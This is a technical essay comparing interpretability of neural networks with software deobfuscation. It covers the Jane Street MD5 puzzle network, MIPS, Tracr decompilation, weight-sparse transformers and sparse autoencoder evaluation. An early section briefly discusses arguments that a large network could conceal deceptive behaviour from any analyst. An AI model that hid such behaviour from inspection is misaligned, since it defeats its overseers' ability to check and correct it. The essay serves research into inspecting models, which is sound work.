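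A better experiment would train one pair of networks that differ only in the labels, and several more that differ only in their starting weights. The second group would show how much variation is normal. If the prediction is right, the pair would match almost exactly.

Relabelling hides the user's words from a server that doesn't know the new numbers. But it hardly obscures the computation, just as renaming every variable before compiling a program leaves the machine code essentially unchanged.

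### Whether reading a network could be intractable

According to one argument from cryptography, some networks could not be read with any tool that researchers could build. A network can imitate a very wide range of programs, including cryptographic ones, and for some of those no practical procedure can determine how they behave on all inputs. This challenges an assumption behind every comparison so far, that an analyst with enough skill and time could read a network.

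Vaintrob accepts this argument for the networks that could exist in principle. He even thinks a network about the size of GPT-3 could conceal deceptive behaviour from any analyst that fits in the universe. But he argues that training finds algorithms that a gradual process can learn, rather than picking at random from all possible networks, and he expects these algorithms to be far from "maximally cryptographic", a term he admits is vague.

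He compares this with software verification. No method can prove interesting properties of every program, but engineers have proved such properties for important real programs, because people write those programs in ways that make proofs feasible. He also points out that most AI safety experts would expect that a much more capable, friendly AI with access to the training process could vouch for a smaller trained system. He considers the remaining questions practical, such as whether good methods will arrive in time and at an acceptable cost.

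The theoretical difficulty remains even when the task is restricted to realistic inputs. *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies explanations that apply only to inputs resembling the training data, as judged by a separate detector. It proves that, under basic assumptions, finding such an explanation is at least as hard as interpreting the detector. Like the proofs about flattened code and scrambled arithmetic, this result concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how hard a typical trained network is to interpret.

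Vaintrob's reply also has a gap, because people may not be able to read an algorithm that training can find. He doesn't claim to have closed it. He wanted only to show that blanket arguments against interpretability fail, and he says that none of the favourable scenarios he describes is more than 50% likely.

Simplifying arbitrary obfuscated arithmetic expressions is NP-hard, but deobfuscation researchers could check whether this worst case mattered in practice by running their tools on test sets with known answers. The tools solved nearly all the expressions in several large sets. Interpretability researchers can run a similar test on small networks built or trained for the purpose, but not on large language models, because they have no known answers to check against.

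## How far does simplification go on networks without superposition?

If superposition is what makes a network hard to read, the methods that simplify obfuscated programs should work on a network without it. Researchers have a few such networks to try: one built by hand, others produced by a compiler, and some trained under rules that discouraged features from sharing neurons. All of them are smaller and tidier than a commercial language model, so success on them would not prove that superposition is the only obstacle in other networks. Failure would be more informative, because superposition could not explain it.

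### A hash function built from neurons

Jane Street, a trading firm, released a neural network for anyone to download, weights included, as a puzzle in which solvers had to find out what the network did. It took a short text such as "vegetable dog" and returned 0 for almost every input. Jane Street later described how a university student named Alex solved it.

Alex saw immediately that nobody had trained this network, because every weight was a whole number. The designers had written a program out of neurons. He began with the last two layers, as the puzzle suggested. They take a sixteen-byte number *v* from the rest of the network and compare it with a stored number *x*. For each byte, they calculate

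ReLU(*v* − *x* − 1) − 2·ReLU(*v* − *x*) + ReLU(*v* − *x* + 1)

| *v* − *x* | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Third ReLU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

For any larger difference *d*, the three terms *d* − 1, −2*d* and *d* + 1 cancel. The formula is therefore an exact test of equality for whole numbers, but not if the values can be fractions, as the last row shows. The final layer adds the sixteen results and subtracts 15, which leaves a positive number only if all sixteen bytes match.

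The test also defeats the usual way of searching for an input, which is to change it slightly and see whether the output improves. A wrong byte gives 0 whether it is off by 1 or by 200, so the output doesn't show whether a wrong guess is getting closer.

Alex next had to find out how the network calculated *v*. The network had about 2,500 linear layers, and after hours of tracing connections by eye, he gave the whole thing to a solver. Linear formulas can describe a ReLU, which is nonlinear, if an extra variable records whether its input is negative. The solver ran for a long time without finishing, so he looked for ways to shrink the problem.

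Much of the network only copied values. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the nodes passed a number on unchanged, since a value that a later layer needs has to travel through every layer in between. Alex merged a node with the one before it whenever it had a single input with a weight of exactly 1. He also merged neurons that had identical inputs, and skipped every ReLU that could never change anything. Suppose the network contains

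```
c = ReLU(2*a + 3*b)
d = ReLU(c - 5)
```

and `a` and `b` are never negative. Then `2*a + 3*b` is never negative either, the first ReLU does nothing, and the two lines reduce to `d = ReLU(2*a + 3*b - 5)`. By repeating such steps, Alex cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. The solver still didn't finish.

He then worked out the range of values each node could take, one layer at a time. For example, if `a` and `b` are each 0 or 1, `ReLU(a + b - 1)` is also 0 or 1. Many nodes had ranges this narrow, which let him switch to a SAT solver, a program that works only with true-or-false variables. He gave it one variable for each possible value of each node, about 200,000 in all. After a day, the solver had reduced these to 20,000, and it got no further.

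### Recognising the function

Alex reasoned that a solver would probably have cracked random weights, so the puzzle's makers must have chosen a function that is hard to run backwards, such as a hash. The layer widths fitted this idea, because they repeated the same pattern of 48 layers 32 times. He asked ChatGPT which common hash functions repeat a computation 32 times and concluded that nearly all of them do. The clue was weaker than he thought, since the standard description of the hash function MD5 has 64 steps, but the idea was easy to test. He fed texts into the network, hashed the same texts with several functions in ordinary software, and compared the results with the values in the second-to-last layer. Only MD5 matched.

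The stored number *x* was therefore an MD5 hash, and Alex needed to find a text that produced it. As with the password checks discussed earlier, working out what the function was did not reveal such an input.

However, the network's result differed from the true hash for inputs longer than 32 characters. MD5 uses the length of the text in bits, which it stores in several bytes that can each hold at most 255. A length of 384 should be stored as 128, 1, 0, 0, because 384 is 128 + 1·256, but the network stored 384, 0, 0, 0.

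Alex hoped this was a deliberate back door and spent two days investigating it. He recorded the values that each variable takes in an ordinary MD5 implementation, searched the network for neurons with the same values, and traced the error to the first seven layers. Jane Street then told him the error was an accident.

In the end Alex found the text by guessing. Hints in the puzzle pointed to two lowercase English words separated by a space. He had already tried the 10,000 most common words without success, but a longer list contained the answer.

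### Which steps depend on exact numbers

Alex's steps have close counterparts in deobfuscation, though Jane Street doesn't mention it. A ReLU, for instance, acts as a small branch, and we can remove that branch by proving that the ReLU's input is never negative, just as we can remove an opaque predicate by proving that it always has the same value.

| Step in the puzzle | Counterpart in deobfuscation | What the step needs |
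|---|---|---|
| Reading the last layers as an equality test | Working out what a handler does | Whole-number values |
| Merging nodes that only copy | Removing values that a program stores and immediately reads back | A weight of exactly 1 and no other inputs |
| Merging duplicates | Calculating a repeated expression only once, as compilers do | Exactly equal weights |
| Skipping needless ReLUs | Removing opaque predicates | Only the signs of the numbers |
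| Finding each node's range | Working out which values a state variable can take | Any numbers will do, but only whole numbers give a short list of values |
| Using a SAT solver | Using an SMT solver | A short list of values for each node |
| Comparing outputs with known hashes | Guessing a calculation from samples | Outputs that match exactly |
| Trying pairs of words | Guessing a password from its hash | A hash function that the analyst can run |

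Jane Street says that merging the copying nodes was safe because all the numbers were integers, but the step needs only a weight of exactly 1 and a value that is never negative. Trained networks rarely meet even those conditions. A neuron that mainly copies a value might have a weight of 0.98 on that value and small weights on hundreds of others. Merging it would introduce a small error, and such errors could add up over thousands of layers.

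Automatic simplification removed about 96% of the nodes, nearly all of them padding. It couldn't shorten the MD5 calculation, which is complicated however anyone writes it. Alex found neurons that corresponded exactly to MD5's variables, so superposition did not hinder him. To identify the function, he still had to guess at the designers' intentions.

### Turning recurrent networks into Python

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) looked for whole numbers in trained networks. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a memory between items. They used it to try to turn each network into a short Python program.

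MIPS first searches for the smallest network that makes no mistakes on the test data. The weights of such a network still look random, because many different sets of weights behave identically. For example, instead of storing two numbers directly, a network could store their sum and difference, as long as its later calculations reverse the change. MIPS changes the coordinates of the memory until the weights take a simple standard form, then rounds every weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

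Next, MIPS looks for regular spacing between the memory's values. Suppose a one-dimensional memory takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, and the values equal 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2. The network is therefore storing the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. Zhou and Main's obfuscator disguised values the same way, by storing `a*x + b` instead of `x`, although here training produced the encoding by accident. MIPS then lists how the integers in memory change with each input and searches for the shortest formulas that fit the list.

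For a network that adds binary numbers, the memory formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits. One bit was the digit to output and the other was the carry. With clearer names, the program that MIPS produced is:

```
carry = 0
result = []
for c, d in zip(s, t):
    digit = carry ^ c ^ d
    carry = (carry + c + d) > 1
    result.append(digit)
```

This is ordinary column addition in binary. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof covers only the Python code. Tests suggest that the network does the same on every input, but do not prove it.

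For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without the change of coordinates produced a program that updated five interdependent variables using constants such as 190 and 480. With the change of coordinates, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

MIPS produced a completely correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that a network did not learn perfectly, so in the other 30 cases MIPS failed to read a working network. In some of them, noise put a few wrong integers into the list, and no short formula fitted it. Other networks used continuous quantities, for instance to track which digit had appeared most often, so there were no integers to find. MIPS solved addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

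The networks were tiny. Sixteen tasks needed a memory of only one dimension, and none needed more than 81. Michaud and colleagues found that a network usually stores *n* integers in *n* dimensions. The directions are often not at right angles, but a change of coordinates can separate them exactly. Superposition is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the failures.

### Translating compiled transformers back into source

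A tool called Tracr can compile a program into a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can do. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) points out that such a network is readable because of how the compiler builds it, so its readability is not evidence about what training produces.

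One researcher used Tracr to compile about 550,000 random RASP programs into transformer weights, then trained a second transformer as a decompiler to translate the weights back into RASP. Analysts of protected software collect similar pairs when they run known code through a protector.

When the decompiler wrote whole programs by itself, 26% of them matched the original word for word, 91% ran, and 73% behaved like the original. As in ordinary decompilation, a correct translation can differ from the original source. Some of the random programs were easy to match because they did nothing useful, such as one that returned an empty value for every item, but the decompiler also recovered more complicated ones.

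The decompiler had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it translated, a ratio that would be impractical for a large language model. The training set also left out the largest compiled networks and the many random programs that Tracr could not handle. A more serious limit is that the decompiler learned to read patterns specific to one compiler. Tracr's weights form clear lines and triangles in otherwise nearly empty matrices, and ordinary training does not produce these patterns.

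### Training a transformer with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make weights readable through training itself. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and reduced the number they kept over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains. A milder rule keeps about a quarter of the activations.

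Each neuron in such a network has only a few input and output connections. Spreading one concept over many neurons, or using one neuron for many concepts, takes extra connections, which are limited, so training favours simpler arrangements.

To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote twenty tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, it must close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. For each task, they used a pruning algorithm to search for the smallest circuit that still chose well when everything outside it was frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers froze only the circuit and left the rest of the network running, the model failed the task.

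The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early neuron is active on either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that this task uses, so a researcher might have been able to find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

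Another circuit decides whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and chooses two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two brackets among fifty tokens give an average of 0.04, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among ten. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a small circuit alone, because the researchers used their explanation to predict mistakes on inputs they had not used to find it.

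Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, but they lose most of that speed when a few weights are scattered among zeros. Gao and colleagues think the method will probably never produce a model that competes with the best dense ones. They also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their 2026 survey. Making the network larger without adding nonzero weights improved both ability and readability.

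Some superposition also remained on the harder tasks, where some concepts were still spread over several nodes that had other functions too. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to any network, or that much wider sparse models might eliminate it.

They also made a first attempt to connect a sparse model to a dense one, by training translators between the two models' activations at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of an opening quotation mark from double to single and used the translators to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close the text with a single quotation mark. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect.

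### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated much of this work on a collection of simple stories and reported the results in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, but on a third only some of them did. The post is mainly about whether the circuits show what the model really does.

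In one task, the model has to continue a phrase about a named person with "he" or "she". The researcher replaced these answers with nonsense, so that "is" was correct after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit that followed it more than 95% of the time, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task.

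A second test used sentences about two people, in which the last word, "him" or "her", refers to the first person. Pruning used only sentences with one man and one woman, where a circuit can always get the right answer either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The complete model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Yet many of the pruned circuits gave the wrong answer on nearly all same-gender sentences.

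Constant propagation and dead-code elimination, when a tool applies them correctly, preserve what a program does on every input. Pruning, however, changes a network's behaviour by replacing most of its activations with constants, then searches for the combination of remaining parts that does best on a set of examples. The search can combine existing parts into a new mechanism. In the replication, some nodes changed meaning. For example, one responded to men's names in the original model but to women's names in the pruned one.

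The replication froze the deleted nodes at zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but averages might have given more faithful ones, though with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. According to the post, the pruning method is at fault, and whether sparse training is a good idea remains an open question.

### Reading single weights and single neurons

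Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set one weight to zero, record where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule describing those places. For one weight, the predictions changed most near words about speech, such as "called" and "shouted". They don't prune the model or choose a task in advance.

They then remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. For the rule to pass, this must recover at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring the weight only in the other places must recover at most 25%. The rule may cover at most half of the text. A weight counts as reliably interpretable only if its rule also works across ten new pieces of text.

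| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on one new text | Nonzero weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense, general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest pair to compare because they have the same architecture. The sparse one has about six times the share of interpretable weights. Even in the best model, 85% of the surviving weights have no reliable short description of this kind. The share with one is higher, at roughly a quarter, among the weights with the largest effects. A rule describes only when a weight matters, so an analyst would still have to work out what the weight contributes.

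Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Their model, trained on short children's stories, has five layers of 8,192 neurons, and only eight neurons in each layer can be active at a time. They gave a language model a description of a neuron and asked it which of several texts would activate that neuron. It chose correctly 87% of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 61% of the time for those of a dense model that predicted the stories equally well. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

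For 14 of 15 prompts, Korznikov and colleagues found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that kept at least 95% of the model's probability for its answer. The typical circuit had 12 neurons. They found the circuits by setting all the other neurons to zero, so the doubts about pruning apply here too.

They then trained a dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. The two layers were meant to perform the same calculation, so most of the difference between them should come from how tightly the features are packed. Researchers can test a method for unpacking features by applying it to the dense layer and comparing the result with the known sparse neurons.

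## Can features be recovered as analysts recover a hidden instruction set?

A researcher first needs to know the direction of each feature to translate a network's activations into feature values, just as an analyst needs to know the handlers to translate bytecode. Researchers use sparse dictionary learning to try to find those directions without knowing in advance what the features are. The method searches a large collection of recorded activations for a set of directions, called a dictionary, so that each activation is roughly a sum of a few of them.

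### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of a larger network. Its encoder turns the activations *h* into a much longer list *z*, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

*z* = ReLU(*Uh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Training sets the numbers in *U*, *b*, *D* and *c*. Shi and colleagues call the entries of *z* "latents" because no one has yet shown that they are the network's features. Each column of *D* is the direction that one latent adds to the activations.

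Training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many latents at once. The researcher chooses its weight *λ*. The columns of *D* must have length 1. Otherwise, training could halve every latent and double every column, which would reduce the penalty without making the latents sparser.

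The pentagon example, with five features in two neurons, shows why the penalty matters. Suppose only feature 2 is active, with a value of 1, so the neurons hold 0.309 and 0.951. A dictionary of the five feature directions reconstructs these values exactly with one latent at 1. A dictionary of the neuron axes also reconstructs them exactly, but with latents of 0.309 and 0.951, which add up to 1.26. The reconstruction error is the same for both dictionaries, but the penalty is lower for the feature directions.

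No other dictionary does as well if the features appear one at a time. Steps with a total length of 1 can reach a point at distance 1 only if they all go straight towards it, so the dictionary must contain that direction.

The penalty also makes latent values too low. If a feature has a value of 1 and its latent has the right direction, the loss is (1 − *z*)² + *λz*, which is smallest at *z* = 1 − *λ*/2. Newer designs avoid this error. TopK, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents on each input.

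A researcher interprets a latent by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for what they have in common, or asking a language model to do so. The researcher can also add the latent's direction to the activations and observe how the network's output changes.

### When the original directions are the only solution

If two dictionaries explain the same activations equally well, more data of the same kind will not show which one is right. A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one solution, apart from the order of its directions. Identifiability depends on how many features are active together and how their directions overlap.

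*Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses a condition on the "spark" of the directions, which is the size of the smallest linearly dependent group (one in which some direction is a weighted sum of the others). If at most *k* features are active at once and the spark is greater than 2*k*, two different sets of feature values cannot produce the same activations. The pentagon has a spark of 3, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. This is enough for one active feature but not for two, so features 1 and 3 together can look like feature 2.

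The spark condition guarantees unique feature values once the directions are known, but finding the directions requires further conditions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a theorem about finding them that applies even when there are more features than dimensions. The theorem requires a limit on how many features each recorded activation contains, and at least as many activations as features.

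The features also have to vary separately. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and always appear together, each with a value of 1. Two separate latents would add 2 to the sparsity penalty, but a single latent pointing between them would add only 1.41. The autoencoder would merge the features, and nothing in the data would show that this was wrong.

Even when a unique solution exists, an autoencoder may not find it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features minimise an autoencoder's loss if features are extremely rare, the autoencoder has enough latents and all feature directions are at least 90 degrees apart. But a space of *m* dimensions can hold at most 2*m* such directions, so the theorem does not cover a layer with ten times as many features as dimensions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the usual encoder is probably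 too simple to find the solutions the theory describes, since it applies one nearly linear step, whereas sparse optimisation runs a separate search for each input.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*. They draw on a theorem that networks trained for classification recover the underlying features up to a linear mixture, and on results showing that sparse coding can undo such a mixture. However, according to Shi and colleagues, Klindt and colleagues note that the theorem assumes as many dimensions as features, which excludes superposition.

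Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how many are active at once, so nobody can check whether it meets these conditions. Some representations also do not fit the assumed form. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle within a plane, which a dictionary of single directions can only approximate piece by piece.

### Tests with known features

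Researchers can generate activations from features they have chosen and test whether an autoencoder finds them, just as an analyst can run known code through a protector.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each example. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, and counted a feature as found if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

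When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. Three other leading designs found almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. One of them, BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number on each input, found 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions, so the other designs failed for some other reason.

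Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much rarer than others, as they probably are in language. The most common appeared in about one example in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions. The rare features it misses may also be the ones that matter most to someone looking for unusual behaviour.

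Random directions are a simplification, since a trained network chooses its own. Karvonen and colleagues used a more realistic test, described by Shi and colleagues. They trained transformers on written records of chess games. To predict legal moves, such a network has to keep track of the board, and the researchers know what is on every square. They measured how well single latents identified properties of the board, and how well groups of highly precise latents could rebuild the whole position:

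| Method | Identifying single properties | Rebuilding the board |
|---|---|---|
| Best autoencoders, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Autoencoders, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples of a property they have already chosen. The autoencoders had no labels and still recovered much of the board from the trained network, though not from an untrained one. The probes show that nearly all the information about the board was in the network, but the autoencoders missed a good part of it.

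The chess study also shows how easily such a test can mislead. The autoencoders scored 0.52 for rebuilding the board from the first layer, even though probes found little information about the board there. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers left out pieces that had not moved from their starting squares.

### Autoencoders held near random directions

Researchers can't check a language model's autoencoder against a known board, so they judge it indirectly. Korznikov and colleagues measured how well autoencoders do on the usual tests when they can't learn their directions freely. They used autoencoders with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with 2,304 dimensions in each layer.

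In one baseline, they froze the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In another they froze the encoder's directions instead. In a third, the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one latent | Causal editing |
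|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder held near random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For concept detection, the researchers picked the latent that best separated two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews. Guessing would score 0.5. They suggest that with so many latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. For causal editing, they changed latents to make the model, for example, place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

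Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each latent from up to 15 texts and then use the description to predict which of 100 other texts activated it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the one held near random directions.

Their conclusion that the baselines match trained autoencoders is somewhat too strong. Their summary compares the trained autoencoder with whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline did best on all of them. Across different layers, models and designs, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for concept detection and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

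The baseline held near random directions could still learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Freezing the decoder completely lowered the editing score to 0.55.

The criticism still has force. Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most about 0.31 with a feature that starts out perpendicular. The autoencoder still scored 0.64 for concept detection and 0.68 for causal editing. Good results on such tests therefore do not, on their own, show that an autoencoder learned the model's features.

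### Splitting and absorption

A recovered instruction set has a definite size because the interpreter contains a fixed number of handlers. But the researcher chooses the size of an autoencoder's dictionary, and a larger dictionary may divide one feature among several latents. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it is like listing separate instructions for adding small numbers and adding large ones.

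Some splits may reflect finer distinctions that the network makes, but the loss can favour splitting even when no such distinctions exist. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues generated data from two clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two latents. The number of latents is therefore not an estimate of the number of features. An autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, had 34 million latents, but only about 12 million of them were ever active.

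Absorption is harder to notice because it leaves an unexplained gap in when a latent is active. Suppose a network has one feature for words that begin with S and a perpendicular one for the word "short". On "short", both features have a value of 1. Two dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly:

| Word | Separate latents | Penalty | With absorption | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | "begins with S" = 1 | 1 | "begins with S" = 1 | 1 |
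| "short" | "begins with S" = 1, "short" = 1 | 2 | "short" = 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the second dictionary, the "short" latent's direction lies halfway between the two features, so it also encodes that the word begins with S. The "begins with S" latent can then stay inactive on "short". This lowers the penalty without adding reconstruction error, so training favours it.

Chanin and colleagues found a latent in Gemma-2-2B that was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short". When they removed the latent for "short", the model's score for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 relative to the other letters. Removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Across many autoencoders, they measured average absorption rates of up to about 35%, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measurements cover only the first letters of words and depend on thresholds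 they set by hand.

The Matryoshka design reduces the problem by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the more specialised latents that follow. In one comparison, it reduced first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but explained two percentage points less of the variance. Making the dictionary too small causes the opposite error, in which one latent merges several features that often occur together.

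### Differences between training runs

Two analysts who correctly decode the same interpreter will agree on what its handlers do, but two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starts may learn different directions. How much they differ varies. Leask and colleagues trained two small autoencoders with 3,072 latents each and found that 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

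Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that recur from run to run carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word. The unstable latents mostly respond to rare details of wording, and they tend to lie in the same few dimensions in every run, so different runs may represent the same information along different axes. In that case, the shared dimensions would be a real finding about the network even though the individual latents were not.

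Even if separate runs learn the same latent, it may not be a basic unit. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions that an earlier one had learned from GPT-2. The second autoencoder had only 2,304 latents, with about four active at a time, yet it explained 55% of the variance in those directions. Many apparent features may therefore be combinations of simpler ones.

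### Activation left unexplained

Autoencoders also leave part of each activation unexplained, and researchers call this part "dark matter". For layer 20 of the larger Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a formula to the unexplained share of the variance in dictionaries of different sizes:

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^(−0.317)

This gives 31% for a dictionary with 16,000 latents and 22% for one with a million. If the formula also holds for larger dictionaries, no increase in size would reduce the share below 18.6%. The fit does not show where this limit comes from. The remainder could include curved representations, errors made by the autoencoder, or features that are active too often for a sparse dictionary.

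The share of variance explained is also a poor measure of how much behaviour remains unexplained. In one network, an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents to represent a direction with high variance, although disturbing that direction after the first word barely affected the output. An autoencoder trained partly to preserve the network's output used only two latents for it. Gurnee and colleagues took a component with only 6–7% of the variance of a concept's representation and exchanged it for that of another concept. The second concept then appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they exchanged the other 93–94%.

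Partial success is harder to judge in feature recovery than in devirtualization. An analyst who has decoded all but three handlers can mark every place in the bytecode that uses one of those three. But the part of an activation that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct does not show how many features are missing or what they do.

### Where recovered features have helped

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Some tests do separate learned directions from random ones. In one, Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 small sentences like the earlier one about John, Mary and the bag, and checked whether changing a few latents had the same effect as replacing the activations with those from a different sentence. Autoencoders trained on sentences of this kind did nearly as well as a reference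 dictionary the researchers had built from properties they knew the model used. A frozen random decoder did much worse, and so did autoencoders trained on general text, though the researchers had put less effort into tuning those.

Recovered features can also give a shorter description of a computation than neurons do. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 latents accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the circuits they interpreted in detail were smaller and preserved only about a fifth of the behaviour.

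Simpler methods often do better than sparse autoencoders when a researcher already knows what to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers that used an autoencoder's latents with ordinary logistic regression on the activations. The latents did worse on average with scarce data, with unbalanced data, with wrong labels, and with test data that differed from the training data. Wu and colleagues found that prompting, fine-tuning and simple probes outperformed autoencoders at steering a model and detecting concepts. In March 2025, a team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoder research lower priority because of similar results.

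One reply is that these comparisons test the wrong use of autoencoders. The title of a 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), recommends using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. The chess results fit this recommendation. The probes were more accurate, but someone had to specify what they should detect, while the autoencoders found parts of the board without such a list. An analyst facing an unfamiliar model has no complete list either, but a latent can suggest a concept the analyst had not considered, which the analyst can then test with a probe or an intervention.

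### Proof for handlers, evidence for features

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* divides reverse engineering, whether of an engine, a program or a network, into three steps: splitting the system into parts, describing each part and testing the descriptions. Devirtualization and dictionary learning differ most in the testing step.

If an analyst thinks the handler for `22` adds two numbers, a solver can compare the handler's formula with `x + y` and may prove them equal for every pair of inputs.

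A latent has an exact formula too, given by one row of *U*, a bias and a ReLU. But its description is in English, so a solver has no second formula to compare it with. Whether a word begins with S is well defined, so a researcher could check every word in the vocabulary, though not every text in which each word might appear. People may disagree about which examples fit a description such as "words expressing kindness".

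Researchers therefore use the description to predict when the latent will be active, and they change the latent to see whether the output changes as expected. Prediction can miss rare exceptions, just as random sampling can miss the one input on which a program behaves differently. A hundred random texts would probably not reveal that the "begins with S" latent is inactive on "short". Changing the latent tests whether its direction affects the output, but the direction can be right while the latent is active at the wrong times. In a toy network with known features, Bal compared 22 features with latents whose directions matched them almost exactly. In a well-trained autoencoder, two of those latents were inactive whenever their feature was present, and in a degraded one, up to 17 were.

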